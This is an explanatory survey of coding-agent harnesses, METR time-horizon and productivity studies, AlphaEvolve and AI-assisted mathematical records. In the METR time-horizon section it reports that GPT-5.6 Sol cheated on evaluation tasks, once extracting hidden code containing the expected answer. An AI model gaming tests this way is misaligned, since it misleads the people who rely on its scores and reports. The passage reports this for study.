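Yang and colleagues argued that models need different tools than people do. They built a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and a search command that returned a short list of matches. Their edit command replaced a range of lines and rejected changes that caused syntax errors. To save space in the context, the harness cut all but the last five results to one line each.

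On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of tasks with a single reply, 11.0% in a loop with an ordinary Linux shell, where the agent types text commands, and 18.0% with SWE-agent's tools. More than half the gain therefore came without any special tools. To find out which tools mattered, the team changed them one at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Solved on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
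| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The agent did worse when it searched one match at a time, as people do in a text editor, than when it had no search commands. It tended to step through every match, which used up its budget or its context window. It also did worse when it was shown whole files, probably because most of the text was irrelevant. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since three percentage points are only nine tasks and results on individual tasks varied considerably between runs.

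*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for models to call the same tools. In the first, called CodeAct, the model wrote Python code that could call the tools. In the other two, it wrote each call in JSON, a standard format for structured data, or as text in a fixed pattern. The study tested 17 models on 82 tasks, such as travel planning and finance problems, that typically required several tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. It also needed fewer turns with code, averaging 5.5 compared with more than 7.5 for the other formats. Code had the highest success rate, sometimes tied with another format, for 12 of the 17 models.

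The advantage of code seems to come from combining calls. A program can use a loop to look up flights to ten cities and compare the prices in one action, while an agent restricted to single calls needs at least ten actions. In a separate test where each task needed only one call, GPT-4 Turbo did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%).

SWE-agent's advantage over the plain shell does not contradict this result, even though shell commands are also code. Wang and colleagues changed only how the model called its tools, while Yang and colleagues changed the tools themselves and what the agent saw after each action.

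### A fixed pipeline without a free-running loop

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model needed to choose its own actions at all. Their system puts every issue through the same stages:

1. The model reads a list of the repository's files and picks the suspicious ones, and a text-similarity search adds more. The model then narrows these down to functions and finally to lines.
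2. The model writes 40 candidate patches, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
3. The system runs the project's existing tests and keeps the candidates that break the fewest. It then runs a test, also written by the model, that tries to reproduce the bug. From the candidates that pass, it submits the most common one.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task. The best open-source agent using GPT-4o solved 30.7%. Several commercial agents did better than Agentless. The best solved 43.0%, but it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as GPT-4o.

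When the system submitted the most common candidate without running any tests, it solved 77 tasks. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and also adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. A perfect selection method would have solved 126 tasks (42%), because at least one of the 40 candidates was correct for each of them.

A score of 77 without running any code suggests that much of the early agents' success came from reading the right part of the repository and writing edits in a manageable format. Making several attempts helped a little. Tests then helped to pick the right one, although only 94 of the 213 tests that reproduced a problem passed once the programmers' own fix was applied. The model never revised a patch after reading an error message, yet it did better than agents that could do so.

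The commercial agents solved more tasks than Agentless when the issue gave no clue about where the bug was, which is where free exploration should help most. A fixed pipeline chooses files early and can't revise that choice after learning something new. The comparison also depends on the models of the time, which Xia and colleagues described as easily confused by the large range of possible actions and feedback, and bad at filtering out misleading information.

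### Tools or just a shell in 2026

Current models are much better at working in a loop, partly because developers now train them on this kind of task. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested whether they still need special tools. They built a harness with interchangeable parts and ran four models in it. One version had eight tools, seven of them for such jobs as reading, editing and searching files, plus bash, the standard Linux shell. The other had only bash for this work. The results on SWE-bench Verified were very uneven:

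| Model | Solved with eight tools | Cost per task | Solved with bash only | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | $0.09 | 10.2% | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | $0.34 | 42.4% | $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | $2.33 | 69.4% | $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B) | 68.6% | $3.14 | 45.4% | $1.72 |

The largest Nemotron model did slightly better without the special tools, at less than half the cost. It did more with each command, so the largest edit in a typical run grew from 18 lines to 54, and it returned to edit the same file less often. The smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, such calls ended 66% of its bash-only runs.

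Fan and colleagues conclude that special tools help models that are weak at using bash and can hold back those that are good at it. Familiarity with a particular way of working seems to matter as well as general ability. Mistral's model had the highest score of the four with tools, but it lost 23 percentage points without them, and a third of its bash-only runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, where it mostly used bash even when it had the tools, it scored somewhat higher without them. Removing the tools also removed the automatic error checks that followed each edit, so the experiment compares two complete interfaces and can't isolate the effect of the number of tools.

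The study also tested written plans, which the model had to make at the start and keep up to date. On SWE-bench Verified, planning raised the smallest model's score from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because without a plan the model often stopped before editing anything. The largest Nemotron model scored 67.8% without a plan and 65.8% with one, but planning cut its costs by about 30%, largely because the model did less rechecking after making its edits.

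The harness mattered most when the context window was small. When the harness did nothing to shorten the history, 79% of runs on SWE-bench Verified ended because they overflowed a 32,000-token window. Removing or summarising old results raised success rates by an average of 36 percentage points. With a 128,000-token window, the benefit was under 3 points. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar pattern. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, changing the harness settings raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two settings gave similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

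### How much depends on the harness and how much on the model

Many comparisons of harnesses are hard to interpret because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail on the next, so some results would change even if the harness made no difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) controlled for this by running the same harness again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal successor to SWE-agent. Switching harness changed about as many results as repeating the run. No harness was consistently best, and where the data were good enough to set a limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 percentage points. However, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

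The gap between harnesses may have been larger for earlier models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published SWE-bench Verified scores for different pairings of model and harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in the fuller SWE-agent. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, scored 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own harness. The scores come from different sources and weren't measured under identical conditions, but they fit the idea that better models depend less on the harness.

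The choice of model matters much more when the models are far apart in ability. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the same harness and eight tools solved 25% of tasks with the smallest model and 69% with Mistral's. Among models of more similar ability, differences between tasks can matter far more than the model or the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a newer and harder set of tasks, estimates that differences between tasks explain 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These percentages depend on what the researchers compared, and adding a much weaker model would increase the model's share.

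The choice of harness affects token use more clearly than success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source harnesses and found that the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. For any one model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. Such figures may not be comparable across harnesses, because usage logs can count stored tokens twice for some and not for others, as *Harness or Model?* (2026) points out.

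All the harnesses in these 2026 comparisons let the model run commands, read the results and continue. None of the studies repeated the single-reply part of the 2024 experiment, so the small differences between harnesses don't show how current models would do with only one reply. There is some evidence that feedback still matters. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs, agents that tested their code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, after adjusting for harness, programming language and run length. The cause could partly run the other way, since an agent close to a working fix has more reason to test it.

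## Voice assistants and coding agents: why users saw different abilities

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, tried to explain why people disagreed so sharply about what language models can do. ChatGPT's voice mode failed simple questions, such as whether to drive or walk to a car wash, while OpenAI's Codex agent could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, or find and exploit security flaws. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes the two groups he had in mind. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembered the silly mistakes. The other used the latest models in Codex or in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for professional programming, mathematics and research.

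Karpathy gave several reasons for the gap. Many people had based their opinions on free or outdated models. Programming also provides verifiable rewards for training, whereas the quality of writing is much harder to score. Businesses also pay well for programming, so the labs focus on it.

### What the comparison mixes together

Codex had tools that voice mode lacked, but voice mode also ran on a much older and weaker model, as Willison (2026) pointed out. When asked for its training cutoff date, voice mode gave April 2024, which Willison took as a sign of a model from the GPT-4o era. Codex also had far more time to think, since a voice assistant has to start speaking almost at once. And people gave the two products different kinds of work. Comparing a failed spoken question with a successful hour of programming therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model's age, its thinking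 time, its tools or the kind of work.

The car wash question can be answered without tools, because it takes no calculation or outside facts. The car has to be at the car wash, so its owner should drive. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, using six different prompts with 20 trials each. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it recommended driving in 85% of trials. When the prompt instead gave details about the car and where it was parked, it did so in 30%. The model was the same throughout, so most of the improvement came from reasoning about the goal before answering.

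The same instructions can work in one product and fail in another. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only the reasoning instructions. When those instructions were inside a longer prompt like those in commercial products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version of the longer prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

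Newer models still make this type of mistake. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions they had written to hide an impossible plan, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, among irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and declined to go along with the plan in only 54.8% of cases. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 44.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14.4%, lower than the older DeepSeek-R1 at 23.8%. In 44.0% of its answers, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but carried out the task anyway. The researchers deliberately selected questions that had made a strong model fail, so these rates don't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. But the results show that voice mode's older model doesn't fully explain its mistakes.

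Some evidence also suggests that progress depends on the subject. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly covering programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This fits Karpathy's account, but it doesn't separate the effect of verifiable rewards from that of commercial value, because programming has both.

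### The same kind of agent with better models

Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that for most of that year he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. With Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, Claude Code generally got things right by default for the first time. GPT-5.1 and its Codex versions had a similar effect on OpenAI's agent the same month. Claude Code could already edit files and run programs in February, so access to tools can't explain why it became dependable nine months later.

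Other programmers remember the same turning point. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. Willison said in a May talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), that coding agents had gone "from often-work to mostly-work". He credited the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that OpenAI and Anthropic had run for most of 2025.

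All of this comes from practitioners' own accounts, which are not fully independent, since Fowler's site quotes Willison. The note on Fowler's site also names GPT-5.2 where Willison names GPT-5.1. Both mention that programmers had time to experiment over the December holidays, so part of the change may have been that more people seriously tried the agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI also kept updating their harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, during 2025, and trained their models to work well in them. In the experiments on SWE-bench, switching between current harnesses usually made only a modest difference, which suggests that the models were the main cause. The direct test would be to run Opus 4.5 in the February 2025 version of Claude Code, but nobody seems to have done that.

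### How small errors add up over a long task

Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes the November models as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line". The formula for small errors in the Tower of Hanoi shows how a modest improvement can have a large effect. If all 50 steps of a task must succeed and each does so 95% of the time, the probability of completing the task is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. At 99% per step, it rises to 61%.

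Checking the work helps too. Suppose the agent runs a check after every step, the check catches 90% of failures, and the agent may then retry the step once. A step now succeeds in one of two ways:

- The first attempt works, with probability 0.95.
- The first attempt fails, the check catches it and the retry works, with probability 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.04275.

Together these give a success rate of 0.99275, or about 99.3%, per step, and about 70% over 50 steps (0.99275^50). On average, the agent needs only two or three extra attempts over the whole task.

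| Success per step | All 50 steps succeed, no checks | All 50 steps succeed, with checks and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 70% |
| 98% | 36% | 89% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |

The check missed most of the remaining failures. With a 95% success rate per step, unlimited retries would raise the success rate for the whole task from 70% to only 77%, while a check that caught 99% of failures would raise it to 86% with a single retry. This is one reason agents do well at programming, where tests and error messages catch many mistakes, and why a task without good checks can remain difficult even if each step is easy.

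The calculation makes strong assumptions. It treats every step as equally hard and every uncaught failure as fatal, although agents often repair early mistakes later. It also assumes that the check never rejects good work and that a failed attempt does no damage, but an agent may have deleted a file before failing.

The least realistic assumption is that failures are independent. An agent that has misunderstood a bug will probably misunderstand it again on the second attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The result varied between attempts only on the remaining third, so retries would have turned far fewer failures into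 successes than the formula predicts.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person with the right expertise. METR chose this measure because agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. Each model then attempts the tasks several times in a harness with tools, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) published in March, the curve is equivalent to

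p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The number β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. For example, if h is eight hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person eight hours, and METR notes that agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, so someone who already knows a project could be considerably faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

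The measure also provides a rough test of the 50-step calculation. If an agent had a constant chance of failing per hour of work and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it would succeed at 80% of tasks lasting about 3.9 hours. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. Part of the discrepancy comes from occasional failures on very short tasks, which flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, closer to the 2.9 hours that a constant failure rate would then give. Task length therefore affects how hard a task is for models, but it doesn't fully determine it.

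### The newest time horizons

When Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, it had the longest time horizon METR had measured, about five hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though with a very wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

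The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A few tasks could therefore change a result considerably. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out the tasks it had made public. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

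By June 2026, a single model's score could depend almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

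On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Models also did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no useful evaluations among those the models designed.

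The rate of growth is more certain than any individual time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those figures could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

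The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on the earlier 228 tasks and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

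### Whether developers work faster

An agent that can complete long tasks may not save a programmer time, because the programmer still has to explain the task and review the result. METR tested this between February and June 2025, when Willison still found Claude Code unreliable. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be careful with users' testimony, including the accounts of November 2025.

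The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on familiar code. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). AI may therefore have made no difference to either group or slowed them down slightly.

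METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the cases where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken them.

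*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports that AI produced a speedup of about 6% overall and about 12% on tasks that the developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the tasks developers never submitted would have raised the estimate, but the analysis can't show by how much because nobody has data on those tasks.

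### Later improvements in 2026

Willison describes further jumps in ability after the second trial. Claude Fable 5, in June and July 2026, was the first of what he calls "Fable class models", which can work persistently towards a goal if the user defines it clearly and provides the right tools. When he asked it to help fix a Safari display glitch, it built its own way to take screenshots and a small server to collect error logs. In November, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and the agent located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres.

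In September and October, he noticed a big improvement in 3D modelling and game design. Games that earlier models had built for him worked but were dull. He then told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game much more fun. It spent 12 hours testing new features and adjusting the rules, and he found the result deeply entertaining. Software can't verify that a game is fun, so his experience suggests that progress has not been limited to work that can be checked automatically, although this is one person's opinion of his own project. In late November, Willison was still undecided about whether Fable 5.2 was another turning point, although he was getting far more done with it.

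A recent experiment offers some support for his view of Fable 5. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR avoided the problem of missing tasks by asking every participant to make the same model-training script run faster. Each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure. It compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

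## Searching for new mathematics with automatic checks

METR could compare Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 on its research task because software can time a training script. If software can score every candidate solution to a problem, a harness can also have a model write thousands of candidates, keep the good ones and ask the model to improve them. This works for unsolved problems, whereas the verifiers for competition problems need a known answer to compare with. The model's parameters don't change, so the gain comes from the search and the score.

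### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. It followed the same lab's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch improved one short Python function at a time and needed millions of model outputs. Its results included a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A cap set is a set of points, on a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of code, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of outputs are enough.

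The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a verifier that returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. The harness picks a parent from its stored population of programs and puts it into a prompt, along with other programs that scored well.
2. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores the result.
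4. If the score is good enough, the harness adds the program to the population, where it can become a parent in a later round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the model supplying variation and the evaluator measuring fitness. If the harness always picked the highest-scoring program, the population could soon consist of near-copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques that preserve variety. Island models let several populations develop separately, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one.

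Unlike a coding agent, the model doesn't choose the next action or when to stop. Each prompt contains only a few programs, so the search can run for thousands of rounds without filling the context window.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer multiplications that, like AlphaEvolve's, works for complex numbers and can be applied to blocks in this way.

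The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly. Two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be split into 4 by 4 blocks five times, and (48/49)^5 is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications.

The condition about blocks matters because Shmuel Winograd had already published a method in 1968 that uses 48 multiplications for ordinary numbers. His method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is generally false for matrices. In 2022, an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, found a method that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

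Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve with a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by numerical optimisation, and AlphaEvolve improved that program rather than writing out the 48 products directly. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications for which that version found a valid method. A method for 4 by 4 matrices is valid if it satisfies 4,096 equations. Once the search has rounded the method's decimals to simple values, a computer can check these equations exactly.

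Some of the other results were much smaller improvements:

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 by 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 3 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 7 matrix | 66 | 63 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Total of the radii of 26 circles packed into a square with sides of length 1 | 2.634 | 2.635 |

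In all, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. They also used it on Google's engineering problems. One resulting program, which assigns jobs to machines in data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The evaluator for this problem was a simulator based on past workloads, so its scores were estimates. Google confirmed the benefit by using the program.

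### Why the score has to be cheap, exact and graded

The evaluator has to be fast because it runs so often. Scoring 10,000 candidates one after another takes less than three hours at one second each, but would take 27 years if each needed a day in a laboratory.

The evaluator has to be exact because the search will favour any candidate that benefits from a mistake in the scoring. In the problem with 26 circles, the improvement was about 0.001. Suppose the evaluator tolerated overlaps of 0.0001 to allow for rounding errors. Every radius in the old record could then grow by 0.00005, which would add 0.0013 to the sum of the radii and appear to break the record without any new idea.

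A graded score lets the harness identify which failed attempts are worth building on. Suppose a program needs five improvements in a fixed order, and the model has a 10% chance of making the next one on each attempt. If the score rises after every improvement, the harness can save each one, and making all five takes about 50 attempts on average. If the score shows only whether an attempt beat the record, the harness can't detect partial progress. If every attempt then starts from the original program and has to make all five improvements at once, the search takes about 100,000 attempts on average.

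Few problems come with a score like this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions, so some of the credit for the results belongs to the people who set up the problems.

### How much the evolution contributes

A harness could use the same evaluator without evolution, by sampling thousands of independent programs from the model and keeping the best. Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, giving the model the same starting program every time. This version did worse than the full system, as did versions with less information in the prompt or only a small model.

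Later evidence is less favourable to evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simpler methods. In one, the model wrote programs independently and the harness picked the best at the end. In the other, the model wrote a batch of programs, saw a random selection of those that had run successfully, regardless of score, and wrote another batch. The independent method had no settings to adjust and the batch method had three, compared with dozens in a typical evolutionary system. The simple methods matched or beat more elaborate ones at finding mathematical bounds. How people framed the problem and what expert knowledge they put in the prompt mattered more than the search method.

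*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source evolutionary system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. With the same budget, it beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9. A search can therefore get similar results without Google's software, but these comparisons can't show what evolution adds because all four systems are evolutionary.

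The results for and against evolution may both be right. Evolution should help most when a solution needs several improvements that the model is unlikely to make all at once. But in many of these problems, the model writes a program that does its own numerical search, and one well-written program may be enough to find the record-setting solution. Models also improved between 2025 and 2026, so a newer one may write in a single attempt what an older one reached after many rounds. The simple methods still need the evaluator, because without it the harness couldn't pick the best program out of thousands.

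### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

Number theory also has problems where the search is difficult but the check is easy. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for its rational points, whose coordinates are both whole numbers or fractions. Known points lead to new ones. On the curve y² = x³ − 2, the line that touches the curve at (3, 5) meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000), and repeating this step produces infinitely many points. The rank of a curve is the number of independent rational points needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite set of exceptions. This curve has rank 1, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

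The record stood at 28 for eighteen years, then rose four times in just over two:

| Rank at least | Date | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set rank 30 as a challenge for AI. A solution consists of the numbers that define the curve and the x-coordinates of 30 points, written as exact fractions. The verifier calculates the y-coordinates and rejects any point that isn't rational. If the 30 points are independent, the rank is at least 30. Showing that it is exactly 30 is harder and relies on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

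This check is exact and takes little computation, but it doesn't show where to look. The human technique behind the records of 2006 and 2024 narrows the search. Elkies started with a K3 surface, which can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that the curves of rank 28 and 29 came from the same surface, whose slices generally have at least 17 independent points. A sieve then quickly scores the slices by how likely they are to have more. It can do this by counting a curve's solutions in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, because curves with many such solutions tend to have a high rank. Software searches for extra points only on the promising curves. It found 12 on the rank-29 curve, and the full list of points can be checked exactly.

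Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Alpöge and Howell found their two curves within a few days, using an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Howell, a cryptographer, both know the field well. The rank-32 curve appeared by 17 October, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted it on the social network Mathstodon. Neither that post nor the record page, *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), mentions AI, so it is unclear whether AI helped find it.

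Epoch AI had hoped that any AI solution to the problem would come from a useful new idea. Neither Epoch AI nor Bischoff explains how Claude searched for the curves of rank 30 and 31, so it is unclear whether the search involved such an idea or relied on Elkies's technique. It is also hard to divide the credit between the model and its two users.

### A proof that came before its formal check

One curve is enough to set a record, but no number of examples can prove a statement about infinitely many cases, such as the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so it is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. In 2019, three mathematicians proved it for waves in two dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension. The result also settles two other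 major problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction.

Software can check such a proof if someone translates it into a formal language such as Lean. For example, this is a statement and proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
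    Even (a + b) := ha.add hb
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, and the part after it is the proof, which uses a result from Lean's mathematical library. Lean breaks the proof into small steps and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original conjecture.

Lean verifies proofs exactly, but it doesn't provide the graded score that AlphaEvolve needs. It can identify the step that fails, but it doesn't measure how close the whole argument is to working, because fixing a single gap may take one more line or be as hard as the original problem.

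Lean can guide a search. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used it in 2024 to check steps while looking for proofs of Olympiad problems. For local smoothing, Lean seems to have been used after the proof was found. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and completed the Lean version the next day. The company published both the Lean version and one in ordinary mathematical language. The key step was a mathematical idea, the construction of a new auxiliary differential equation, rather than a candidate from a scored list.

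These dates indicate that the complete Lean proof confirmed an argument the models had already found. They don't show which tools the models had during the search, so the models could have run calculations or tested smaller steps in Lean.

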